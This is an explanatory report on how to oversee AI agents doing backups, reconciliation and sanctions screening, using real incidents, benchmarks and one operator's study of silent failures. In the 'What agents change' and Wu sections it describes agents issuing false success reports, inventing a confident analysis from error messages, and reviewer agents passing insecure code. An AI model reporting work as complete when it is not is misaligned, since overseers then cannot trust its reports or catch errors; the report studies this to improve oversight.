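# Overseeing AI agents' work that nobody inspects until it fails

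## Work whose errors stay hidden

Organisations depend on a lot of work whose results nobody routinely checks, such as backing up databases, matching bank statements to the ledger and screening customers against sanctions lists. Errors in this work do not disrupt daily operations and surface only when someone needs the result, for example when a server fails and staff turn to the backup, or when an auditor asks for evidence. Companies increasingly give such work to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by choosing one action after another. It queries a database, runs a command or sends a message, reads the result, and continues until it determines that the task is done. A run is one execution of a task by an agent and may process many items. The trace is the stored record of the agent's inputs, actions, tool results and reports. Whoever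 oversees the agents has to decide what to check, how much of it and how often, without any sign of trouble from daily operations.

The problem is older than agents. On the night of 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects online, were trying to repair the standby copy of their main database. At about 23:30, one of them mistakenly wiped a data directory on the live server. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists four procedures that might have restored the data.

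GitLab's main backup was a nightly export of the database to Amazon's cloud storage, but the engineers found the storage empty. The export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program quit with an error. The scheduled job sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked a required signature. A second procedure, snapshots of whole disks, had never run on the database servers because GitLab assumed that its other backups were enough. The standby copy was unusable because the engineers had already emptied it as part of the repair. The fourth procedure was a daily snapshot of the database, meant for loading production data into a test environment, and an engineer had happened to take an extra one about six hours earlier. GitLab restored the database from that snapshot after some 18 hours of copying, but lost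 what users had entered after it was taken: by its estimate, 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

### Latent conditions and the trouble with hindsight

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished two ways in which people contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by the people at the controls. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage "may lie dormant for a long time" until they combine with a local trigger. They tend to come from people further from the controls, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff. At GitLab, the engineer who wiped the live server committed the active failure. The version mismatch and the unsigned emails were latent failures already in place. GitLab's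 own analysis ended by identifying another: nobody owned the backup procedure, so nobody had the job of testing it.

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) restated the idea for doctors, this time using the term "latent conditions" because the decisions behind them may or may not have been mistakes. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Understaffing and an alarm that people have learned not to trust are both latent conditions. The term "latent error" is narrower and means a mistake already made whose harm has not yet appeared.

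Reason's early figures came from nuclear power. An industry institute had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Plant operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and the majority lay in maintenance or in management decisions. Two other studies that Reason cites also found that maintenance played a large part. Among the human problems in running the plants, the largest category was omissions, in which someone did not do something they should have done.

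Critics' main objection, however, is that investigators identified those causes after the event. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) argues that latent conditions are often present all the time and look like causes only after an accident. When a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999, investigators using Reason's model found gaps in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. In the paper's view, these gaps mattered little compared with what the captain did just before touchdown, when he reversed a decision to abort the landing by pulling back the thrust levers without telling the first officer, who was flying. Reason had conceded part of the point, saying at two conferences in 2003, according to the paper, that remote factors are as common in normal operation as before accidents. As early as 1990, he had warned that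 his metaphor of "resident pathogens" would fail if people could find latent failures only in retrospect.

Other objections concern the picture itself. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) review them in *Good and bad reasons*: the model is too linear, it doesn't help users decide what counts as a hole, and, according to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, it assumes the barriers are independent of one another. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a shared image that lets people with very different expertise discuss the same accident. They also report a survey that weakens this modest defence, in which only 30% of health professionals familiar with the model recognised an active error as one of the holes. GitLab's experience supports Leveson's objection about independence. The company lacked one defence because it relied on another that did not work.

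The hindsight objection is weaker for backups and ledgers than for airlines. An engineer can test today whether last night's backup restores, while nobody can say in advance whether thin staffing at an airline will contribute to an accident.

### Hidden failures

Reliability engineers had a concept based on testable questions of this kind twelve years before Reason's paper. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a manual that two United Airlines managers wrote for the US Department of Defense, calls a function hidden if the operating crew would not notice its failure during normal duties. A hidden failure is the failure of such a function. Some hidden functions are active all the time but give no sign when they stop, such as the fire detector in an aircraft engine. Others are idle until something else goes wrong, such as the engine's fire extinguisher.

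Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues use smoke detectors and standby radios as everyday examples of hidden failures in *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, a paper from Airbus and the university in Toulouse. A pilot whose standby radio has died won't notice while the main radio works. Lienhardt and colleagues call the occasion on which someone needs the failed item an "operational demand". The broader term "revealing event" covers anything that exposes a latent error, which in office work can be an audit or a customer's complaint. The detection lag is the time between the error and its discovery. GitLab did not report when its exports had begun to fail, so that lag is unknown, but its engineers discovered another error the same night whose lag is roughly known. When they tried to restart the database, it failed to start because someone had set a connection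 limit far too high almost a year earlier. The limit had caused no trouble until then.

A hidden failure does no direct harm. What it does is remove protection, and Nowlan and Heap show how much with a small calculation. Suppose two items, either of which can do the job, each have a 0.99 chance of surviving a flight. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail before landing is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

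or once in 10,000 flights. If the first has already failed without anyone knowing, the chance of losing both is simply the chance that the second fails, 0.01, or once in 100 flights. The crew sees no difference between the two situations.

Whether a failure is hidden depends on who can observe it, and Nowlan and Heap note that designers can usually make a hidden function evident by adding an instrument. GitLab's failure emails were an instrument of this kind. But an alarm is also a hidden function, because it is silent both when the system is healthy and when the alarm is broken. The remedy that doesn't rely on another alarm is a scheduled test, such as blowing smoke at a smoke detector, which they call a failure-finding task. The test reveals a failure early, at a time when it does little harm. How often to test depends on how often the item fails and how much the protection matters.

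### Maintenance, reconciliation and compliance

In maintenance, reconciliation and compliance work, the person or program doing the work gets no signal when it goes wrong. An event that reveals the error may come months later or never. The three kinds of work differ in what builds up in the meantime.

Maintenance errors usually leave something broken until someone finds it, and they cause a loss only if it is needed in the meantime. GitLab's export could have failed on a hundred nights without harm if nobody had needed it on any of them. One successful restore would have shown that the procedure worked, at least that day, and correcting the version number would have brought back most of the protection at once.

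Reconciliation is the comparison of two records of the same money, and its errors accumulate entry by entry. Synapse Financial Technologies connected financial apps to the banks that held their customers' deposits, and kept records of how much each customer had. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) alleges in its complaint (2025) that Synapse's records disagreed with those of one partner bank as early as September 2023, with the bank holding less than the records implied. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. According to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, a summary of the case, the partner banks found a shortfall of between $60 million and $90 million, and customers could not reach their money for weeks or months while the banks worked through the records. Fixing the process would not have corrected the wrong entries already in the books. Someone would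 still have had to find and correct each one, and finding one correct entry is only weak evidence that the next is correct.

A breach of a compliance duty may come to light only when somebody asks about it. In 2017, Starling Bank, a British online bank, began automatically screening its customers against the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that the system had compared names with only a fraction of the list from the start. The regulator fined the bank £29 million for this and other failings. *Enforcement Watch*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, attributes the fault to a misconfiguration dating from 20 July 2017. The system was checking individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residency, 39 names out of 3,088. It raised no alerts about individual customers between July 2022 and the end of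 January 2023, when a review by the bank's compliance staff found the fault.

That is a detection lag of five and a half years, and people had been questioning the bank's controls for much of that time. An internal audit in November 2018 found significant gaps in Starling's financial crime controls, and the FCA wrote to the bank in March 2021 with concerns that included sanctions controls. Neither uncovered the misconfiguration, so an audit reveals a hidden error only if the auditors look in the right place. The wider weaknesses the FCA lists include a lack of management information on the number of alerts and how it changed over time. Seven months without an alert would have stood out on a chart, but to anyone handling alerts one at a time, it looked as if the bank had no sanctioned customers.

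A bank in such a case is in breach from the first customer it fails to screen, whether or not a sanctioned person ever opens an account. Some harm may also have followed here, as the FCA says that Starling has since reported multiple potential breaches of sanctions. The delay in finding the error also made the repair larger. Starling had to screen its entire customer base again, along with its payments back to 2017.

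### What agents change

These failures all happened without AI agents. Ordinary software can repeat one mistake for years, as Starling's did. Agents extend the problem to work that used to require a person's judgement, such as deciding whether a payment with a garbled reference belongs to a particular invoice. They also do more of this work than any supervisor could read through.

Agents also change the pattern of errors. Ten clerks matching payments make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch what another missed, but ten copies of an agent with the same model and instructions are apt to misread the same kind of payment in the same way every time. An overseer who compares the wrong entries with one another won't notice the error, because they all agree. Once someone finds one such error, though, they know what to search for and can often correct the rest together.

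Agents may also report errors differently from conventional programs. GitLab's export program stopped with an error, which somebody would have read if the mail system had worked. An agent in the same position might retry, work around the error, save an incomplete file and state clearly that the backup had completed. A false success is a report that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. It is worse for the overseer than silence, which might prompt a question. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents produce such reports.

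For example, Wrenfield, an invented mid-sized payments firm, uses agents to match 10,000 bank transactions a month to entries in its ledger, run nightly backups and clear alerts from its sanctions-screening software.

| Work at Wrenfield | A possible latent error | What would reveal it | What grows with the detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching transactions | The agent confuses two customers with similar names | A complaint, or the year-end audit | The number of wrong entries |
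| Nightly backups | The backup leaves out a newly added database | An attempt to restore that database | The chance that someone needs it while it is missing |
| Clearing sanctions alerts | The agent dismisses a true match as a coincidence of names | A regulator's review, or a bank's query about a payment | The number of payments made in breach |

Suppose the matching agent begins to confuse similar names on 1 March and gets one transaction in 200 wrong, or 50 a month. If nobody checks until an auditor does on the following 1 January, the ledger will contain 500 wrong entries. The oldest will have a detection lag of ten months, and the newest a lag of about a day. On each working day in between, Wrenfield's operations manager will have received a report that matching was complete.

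## What agents get wrong in such work and how long it goes unnoticed

The error rate and detection lags in the Wrenfield example are fictional. Researchers have measured error rates for real agents fairly often, since they can set a task whose answer they know and count the mistakes. Detection lags are much harder to measure, because someone has to follow agents in real use for months and work out when each discovered error began.

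### Error rates in bookkeeping

Much of the evidence on reconciliation comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by Mercor, a company that makes tests and training data for AI models. It is built around the month-end close, when accountants bring a company's books up to date and check them against other records. Accounting experts invented ten companies, each with its own ledgers, invoices and spreadsheets, and wrote 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations. Mercor keeps the tasks private. A typical request is short and doesn't list the files to use, so the agent has to find the seven or eight that matter. The experts broke each correct answer into about 14 criteria that a response either meets or fails. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human experts on 97% of the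 criteria.

Nine models tried every task eight times. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average, and 59.4% on reconciliations. Fully correct answers were much rarer. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them, about four tasks, all eight times. On 58% of the tasks, no model ever gave a fully correct answer. Agents evidently make some errors in one run and not in another, even when the files are identical. With tasks this hard, an overseer who finds one reconciliation correct can't assume that the agent would get it right again.

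While reconciling accounts for an invented law firm, an agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 made an error that would be easy to miss. The firm pays certain costs on behalf of its clients and should record them as advances, not as its own expenses. The agent had to compare the ledger of these advances with the firm's general ledger and check that costs were in the right category. Both balances were zero, so the agent reported that they reconciled and recommended only that the firm relabel three entries worth $2,950. But the balances matched because the firm had booked $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an expense, which left the fees out of both. The agent had found the bills but never opened the addendum that settled how to treat them.

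Benchek and colleagues also sorted 74 failures of the three best models by cause. Faulty reasoning caused 59% to 79% of them, depending on the model, and tool misuse caused none. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. This matters for oversight because a wrong judgement about a document appears in the trace only as a confident statement, without the error message that a failed tool call usually leaves.

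Newer models do better. In mid-November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page of current rankings, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at 71.5% and had Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Mercor has since cut the set to 100 tasks and now averages scores over four attempts instead of three. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

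Such scores don't mean that agents are worse at bookkeeping than people. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, scored about 37% on simplified versions of four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the company, and a single overlooked number could ruin a score. Even so, we can't justify checking agents by saying that clerks would do this kind of task more accurately.

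Error rates also depend heavily on the tasks chosen. Benchek and colleagues selected tasks partly because three earlier models had scored low on them, so their results overstate the error rate on everyday work. GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, met 50% of the criteria on their data-entry tasks. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026), the same model prepared a British company's quarterly VAT return from 59 transactions, and the net amount came within 7 pence of the figure that the company's staff had reached. But this was a single return in a vendor's test on its own books, and people had already collected the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. A net total can also be nearly right when the entries beneath it are wrong, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Wrenfield would have to check some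 of its own transactions to find its error rate, because it could adopt neither result as its own.

Every APEX task starts from books that experts have prepared, whereas a working agent starts from the books it left the month before. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, which used a year of financial data from a real software company and compared the models' balances with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. The errors compounded over the following months, leaving the balances more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had worked through the source data and then had trouble correcting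 them.

The 15% is out of date, because the models of 2025 were far weaker than today's. In Barton's comparison, the first model overtook the average accountant only in spring 2025. But errors build on one another in stronger models' work too. The Wrenfield calculation was based on a steady 50 errors a month, each independent of the others. In practice, if the agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, the right customer's invoice stays open, and the agent may later match somebody else's payment to it. A long delay in detection then does more damage than the simple count suggests.

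### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers, unlike bookkeepers, can run automated tests on an agent's work. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied what such tests miss in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They gave 150 programming tasks to each of seven agent frameworks (programs that organise one or more agents into a workflow). Each task required the agent to write secure code or repair a known weakness. The researchers discarded 20 runs that had crashed or timed out, leaving 1,030. They defined a silent failure as code that ran and passed the available functional tests but still contained a security vulnerability. Automated security checks flagged 252 possible silent failures, and manual review confirmed 170.

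In one task, a program built system commands from text supplied by outsiders, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless text, so the program passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 36 it had added a protection that an attacker could get around, and in the other 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability. Some frameworks included a reviewer agent, but in all of their most frequent failure patterns, the reviewer let the flaw through. In one case, a planning agent split a job into steps but left out any restriction on which folders the program could read. A coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking only that the functions were complete.

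Bai and colleagues also found similar insecure solutions across different frameworks. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o mini, so this fits the expectation that copies of one model make the same mistakes, although the frameworks also shared the same tasks and nearly the same prompts. The 170 failures amount to 16.5% of the runs, but this is not a reliable estimate for other work, because GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and the researchers picked later tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types, not to represent ordinary programming. The count also leaves out any vulnerability that the automated checks missed. Because the researchers examined the code straight away, the study doesn't show how long the flaws would have lasted in use.

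An agent made a similar omission in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax cases. A client called Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve her tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The omission does no harm if the sale goes through as planned, but she would lose the exemption if it fell through and the next buyer took until autumn 2027.

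Omissions were also the largest category of human problems in Reason's figures from nuclear plants. They are hard to catch in review. Someone who reads the advice to Anna line by line will find nothing wrong with any line, and can notice the omission only by knowing what should have been there.

### Silent failures in one running system

A benchmark run ends when the agent hands in its answer. To see what happens afterwards, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a system in daily use. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect material, write digests and analyses, and send them out over WhatsApp and Discord. It has run on a single Mac since early March 2026, with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its code and configuration. Wu recorded every fully investigated incident between 9 April and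 2 June in which the system failed while all automated indicators stayed green. There were 22, or one every two and a half days.

Wu classified the incidents by how the error escaped notice, since the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs.

| Class | How the error escaped notice | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | The code was right, but the Mac behaved differently from the development machine | A malformed character crashed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for seven days | 1, plus 6 lesser events |
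| Wrong design assumption | The code relied on a file location or format that did not hold in real use | A component couldn't find a file and ran without its filter for five days | 4 |
| Swallowed or diluted error | A layer of software dropped the error or stripped out its cause | A digest failed two days running with the message "Bad Gateway", when the real cause was an exhausted free quota | 5 |
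| Invented content | A language model turned error messages or stray text into a plausible report | An error page became an industry analysis | 4 |
| Omitted step or blind diagnosis | Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule | 8 |

Wu considers invented content the most dangerous class. The industry analysis came from a nightly job that used a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes, then made a final call to the model to look for connections among them. One night a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. The script wrote error messages to the same output as its results, so the store of extracted points filled up with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The final call produced a confident analysis of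 a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important part of the repair changed a few characters to send error messages to a separate output.

GitLab's failed export left an empty storage folder, which anyone who opened it would have recognised as a failure, whereas the user of Wu's system received a normal-looking report. On another occasion, the model had a list of research papers as background and announced a software release that never happened. In a third case, the model call in a weekly review job failed, a fallback script sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, and the status file wrongly recorded that a model had written it.

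Most of the 22 incidents began in the scripts, schedules and permissions around the models. Few were mistakes that benchmarks count, so a model with a perfect score on an accounting benchmark could still have taken part in most of them. Even when a model invented something, Wu blames the surrounding system for feeding it error messages or unlabelled text. The job that never ran had passed its tests but was missing from the schedule, because a person had to remember to add it. It left no log to search. In another incident, the agent saved notes under a filename that the software reserved for a control file. For the next 13 hours, the system answered every message from the user with a code word and deleted it before sending, so the user received nothing.

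### How long the failures lasted and who found them

Wu reports silent failures lasting between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, a backup job that copied data to an external disk kept failing because macOS, by default, denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk. Wu and Claude, which helps run the system, tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The same restriction had blocked their diagnostic commands, which returned nothing, and the system logged this as normal. They finally found the cause in the operating system's log.

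The 60 days probably overstate the detection lag. Wu calls the period a silence in one place and an investigation in another. The investigation tested six explanations, so for part of that time the failure was known but unexplained. The other durations are rough too. Wu gives 13 hours as the minimum but also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. The summary gives a range of hours to days for invented content, although the faulty weekly review went unnoticed for weeks.

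These records could hardly have included long lags. Nobody has investigated the failures that are still silent, so they aren't among the 22, as Wu acknowledges. The system was also only three months old when the study period ended, so no failure could have lasted longer than that. By comparison, Starling's screening fault went undiscovered for five and a half years. Wu's data show that silent failures lasting days or weeks happen in a closely watched agent system, but not how common lags of a year are.

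Within those limits, Wu sees a pattern in how long failures lasted. The next run or a test quickly exposed ordinary bugs in the code. The failures that lasted were in places no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions or the monitoring itself. Wu estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair, though the backup failure, which took weeks to diagnose, must have been an exception. These findings rest on a small number of cases from one system. Wu and Claude classified the failures themselves, with no independent coders to compare against. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper.

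A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures. Typical remarks were that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week for this reading, with no programming allowed, and it continued to find more failures than the automated checks did. Wu points out that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The figure also excludes every failure that the tests caught, because those never became silent incidents.

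It also comes from a system that mainly produces text for someone to read. Nobody at Wrenfield reads the backups, and the operations manager sees only a report that matching is complete. Most of Wu's failures came to light because someone read the output. Failures in work without a reader probably take longer to detect, although Wu doesn't compare jobs with and without one.

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed how the system's own audit, a daily run of those 827 checks, had performed on the first 15 incidents. As it stood before each incident, the audit would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. With the checks added afterwards, it would at least partly block a recurrence of 13. Wu concludes that audits prevent known failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

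The zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An incident entered the records only if every automated indicator had stayed green, so a failure that the audit caught in time would never have been among the 15, and we can't tell from these figures how many failures the audit prevented. The 13 is a rating by the people who had written the new checks. Wu's reasons for the misses are more informative. In 12 of the 15 incidents, no check had ever covered that kind of failure, so running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped. Starling's 2018 audit missed the misconfigured list for much the same reason.

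Better figures on detection lag will have to come from organisations that run agents, and Wu argues that every incident report should record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. At Wrenfield, the report on the mismatched payments would record that the first wrong entry was made on 1 March and that the auditor discovered the problem on 1 January. After a few dozen such reports, the company could work out its typical lag for each kind of work and see which errors its own staff had found before an outsider did.

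## Listing the work, including what was never done

The first step in designing checks is to list the work the agents should have done. Auditors call this list the population, the full set of items they want to draw a conclusion about, such as every payment in March. If an item is missing from the population, nobody will check it, however large the sample. The easiest list to get is the agents' own record of completed work, but it leaves out everything they skipped or never received.

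### Checking in both directions

An auditor who suspects false entries in a ledger picks some entries and looks for the evidence behind each, such as an invoice or a bank record. To find missing entries, the auditor has to pick documents and look for the entry each should have produced. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling from the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, warns that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones and have to select from a source that includes the omitted items. Shipping documents can reveal unrecorded sales, because a warehouse produces them whether or not anyone records the sale. Payments after the year end can reveal unrecorded debts, because some settle bills that belonged in the old year's books.

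Suppose Wrenfield's bank statement for March has 10,000 lines, and the ledger has 10,000 entries the agent marked as matched. The totals agree, but the agent skipped 30 lines of the statement and marked 30 ledger entries as matched although no payment had arrived. Someone who traces ledger entries back to the statement can find the 30 false matches, but even tracing all 10,000 entries won't reveal the skipped payments, because no matched entry leads to them. To find those, someone has to start from the statement and look for each line in the ledger. Either check can find a payment credited to the wrong customer, if the checker looks at who paid.

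For backups, the two lists are the schedule of jobs and the log of jobs that ran. A checker can use the log to test whether each job left a usable file, and the schedule to find jobs that never ran. If the schedule covers 12 databases a night, there should be 372 backups for the 31 nights of March. If the log shows only 370, two are missing. But the schedule may itself be incomplete, as it was in Wu's system, where a finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule. If the hosting company's bill for March lists 13 databases, one of them has had no backup all month. Comparing the schedule with the log wouldn't reveal that, so Wrenfield should start from the bill.

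A reviewer can find wrongly dismissed sanctions alerts by rereading the ones the agent closed. To find alerts the agent lost, the reviewer has to start from the screening software's record of the alerts it raised. Neither list includes customers whom the software failed to screen properly. Starling's staff could have reread every closed alert without discovering that the system was using only a fraction of the sanctions list. To find such errors, someone has to compare the government's published list with the one in the software, and the customer database with the names the software has screened.

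An overseer can check one list against another, but any of them may be incomplete, and the checking has to stop somewhere. A sensible place to stop is a list that an outsider keeps for their own reasons. A bank records payments because it owes the money, and a hosting company lists databases because it charges for them. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, likewise treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors who rely on a company's own lists must test whether the lists are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over them. The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, gives examiners a simple way to test reports of customer accounts, which is to reconcile the balances to the general ledger. An account missing from the report usually shows up as a difference in the total. Reconciling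 doesn't catch an item that is missing from both sides. The law firm in Mercor's benchmark had two balances that agreed because neither included the contract lawyers' fees.

An ordinary program can compare two lists in full every night, so this part of the checking doesn't require sampling. People still have to choose the lists and explain any differences.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

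US banks must watch for signs of money laundering. They use software that applies rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when a payment or a pattern of payments fits one. Staff review the alerts and report suspicious activity to the government. However carefully they review the alerts, they learn nothing from them about transactions the bank leaves out of the software. At TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, the software did not monitor 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey set out these facts in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), a criminal charge to which the bank pleaded guilty.

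The bank began limiting what it monitored as early as 2008. After about 2011 it left out the transfers between its own accounts, most cheques, and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that carries wages and bill payments. It never systematically reviewed these exclusions. Some of the payments carried little risk, but in 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH transfers to medium, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Employees proposed monitoring ACH that year and again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

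So some people at the bank knew about the gap, and prosecutors blame a policy of keeping costs flat. A better list would not have paid for the missing monitoring, but the bank's own reports also hid the gap from anyone who relied on them. According to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, an internal review in 2017 correctly reported that the software did not monitor domestic ACH payments. Later reviews reported that it covered ACH, when it covered only the small international part. FinCEN says the mistake persisted because the bank never mapped or tested which types of transaction the software covered. (TD Bank neither admits nor denies the facts in the order beyond those in its guilty plea.) The scale of the gap became clear in 2023, as the bank prepared to replace the software. Over a test period of five and a half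 months, the new system would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one.

Adding a type of payment to the software did not always help. In August 2020, the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two existing scenarios for wire transfers. These flagged personal customers only above $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so in the prosecutors' view the scenarios were set to detect activity that effectively could not occur. The following year, the bank told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle. AS 2315 requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, but these scenarios gave a Zelle payment almost no chance of being selected.

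Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The excluded payment types explain only part of this, because much of the money was cash. Around 2011, the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. FinCEN also found more than 4,000 late reports of large cash transactions. Managers traced some of the delays to the bank's inability to compare the reports it should have filed with those it had filed, which is the same check as comparing a schedule with a log. The Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, puts the combined penalties at $1.8 billion.

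### Testing below the alert threshold

Even when software checks every transaction, staff usually review only those above some threshold. Banks can find out what they are missing through below-threshold testing. Investigators review a sample of transactions from just under the threshold as if they were alerts, and the bank calculates what share should have led to a suspicious activity report. If the share is high, the bank should lower the threshold.

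U.S. Bank ran such tests from at least 2007. In a *Statement of Facts* agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, its parent company admitted limiting the number of alerts to suit the size of its staff. The monthly quota for one monitoring tool fell from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In the year to November 2011, 30% to 80% of the below-threshold items that investigators tested led to a report, depending on the rule. The bank didn't have enough investigators to act on these results, and it stopped the tests in about April 2012. An employee instead wrote in the minutes that the tests stopped because most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, although fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind that claim.

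The bank later estimated what its monitoring had missed. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), the analysis produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports for just six months. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the tests covered only four rules. But we should expect a lower rate over a wider range, because suspicious items probably become rarer further below the threshold. A sample from just below the threshold can therefore help a bank decide whether to move it, but not estimate how much it is missing in total. For that, the bank needs random draws from everything below the threshold, and separate draws from any payments that never enter the software and so have no score.

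The tests are also easy to neglect. In 2018, after another bank had got into trouble for stopping them, a TD Bank executive assured an internal committee that the bank tested each of its scenarios. From 2018 to 2022, it tested one of about 40.

Agents create a similar threshold when they decide which items to pass to a person. Suppose Wrenfield's matching agent gives each match a confidence score and refers anything under 80% to staff. A reviewer should test some matches that scored between 80% and 85%, and a few at random from the rest. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* similarly recommends testing some items with lower amounts, or outside the customary selection criteria, so that the company can't predict what its auditors will examine.

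### Deciding which tasks come first

Once the lists are ready, the overseer has to decide where reviewers should spend most of their time. Four questions help rank the tasks.

1. What event would reveal an error? It may reveal only some errors. Customers complain when a payment is missing from their account, but less often when they receive credit for somebody else's.
2. How long is the detection lag likely to be? The company's own incident reports are the best guide. Without them, the overseer can use the date of the next revealing event that is certain to happen, such as the year-end audit.
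3. Can anyone undo the harm once the error comes to light?
4. How many items does one mistake affect? A misread reference may affect a single payment, while a wrong setting affects everything that passes through the system until someone corrects it.

Tasks whose errors do irreversible harm should come first, ordered from the longest lag before discovery to the shortest. The overseer can rank the others by how much repair work would have built up by the time of discovery, which is roughly the number of errors a month, times the lag in months, times the work needed to correct one. Scoring each answer from one to five and adding up the scores could let a low score for volume cancel out the fact that the harm is permanent.

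At Wrenfield, the sanctions alerts come first. The company can't take back a payment to a sanctioned person, and no event is certain to reveal the error, since a regulator may not look for years. Backups come next. Lost data may be gone for good, but the company can find a bad backup at any time by trying to restore it. Matching comes last, although it probably produces the most errors, because staff can correct a ledger entry and the annual audit puts some limit on how long an error goes unnoticed.

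### Defining an error and a tolerable rate

Reviewers need a definition of an error that two people would apply the same way. "The match is wrong" is too vague, because reviewers may disagree about a payment that the agent credited to the right customer but the wrong invoice. A checkable definition names the records to compare and the differences that count as errors. For Wrenfield, an error could be a ledger entry whose customer, invoice or amount disagrees with the bank statement and the customer's payment advice, or a payment with no matched entry after three working days. The deadline catches omissions, because without it an unmatched payment could count as unfinished forever. To test the definition, two reviewers can judge the same 20 items separately and rewrite it wherever they disagree.

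An overseer may want to count both wrong results and breaches of procedure, but it is important to count them separately because a single combined figure would be hard to interpret. Auditors often test whether staff followed a rule, such as getting approval before paying a bill. As the PCAOB points out, a payment with no record of approval may still be correct, so breaches are usually more common than wrong entries.

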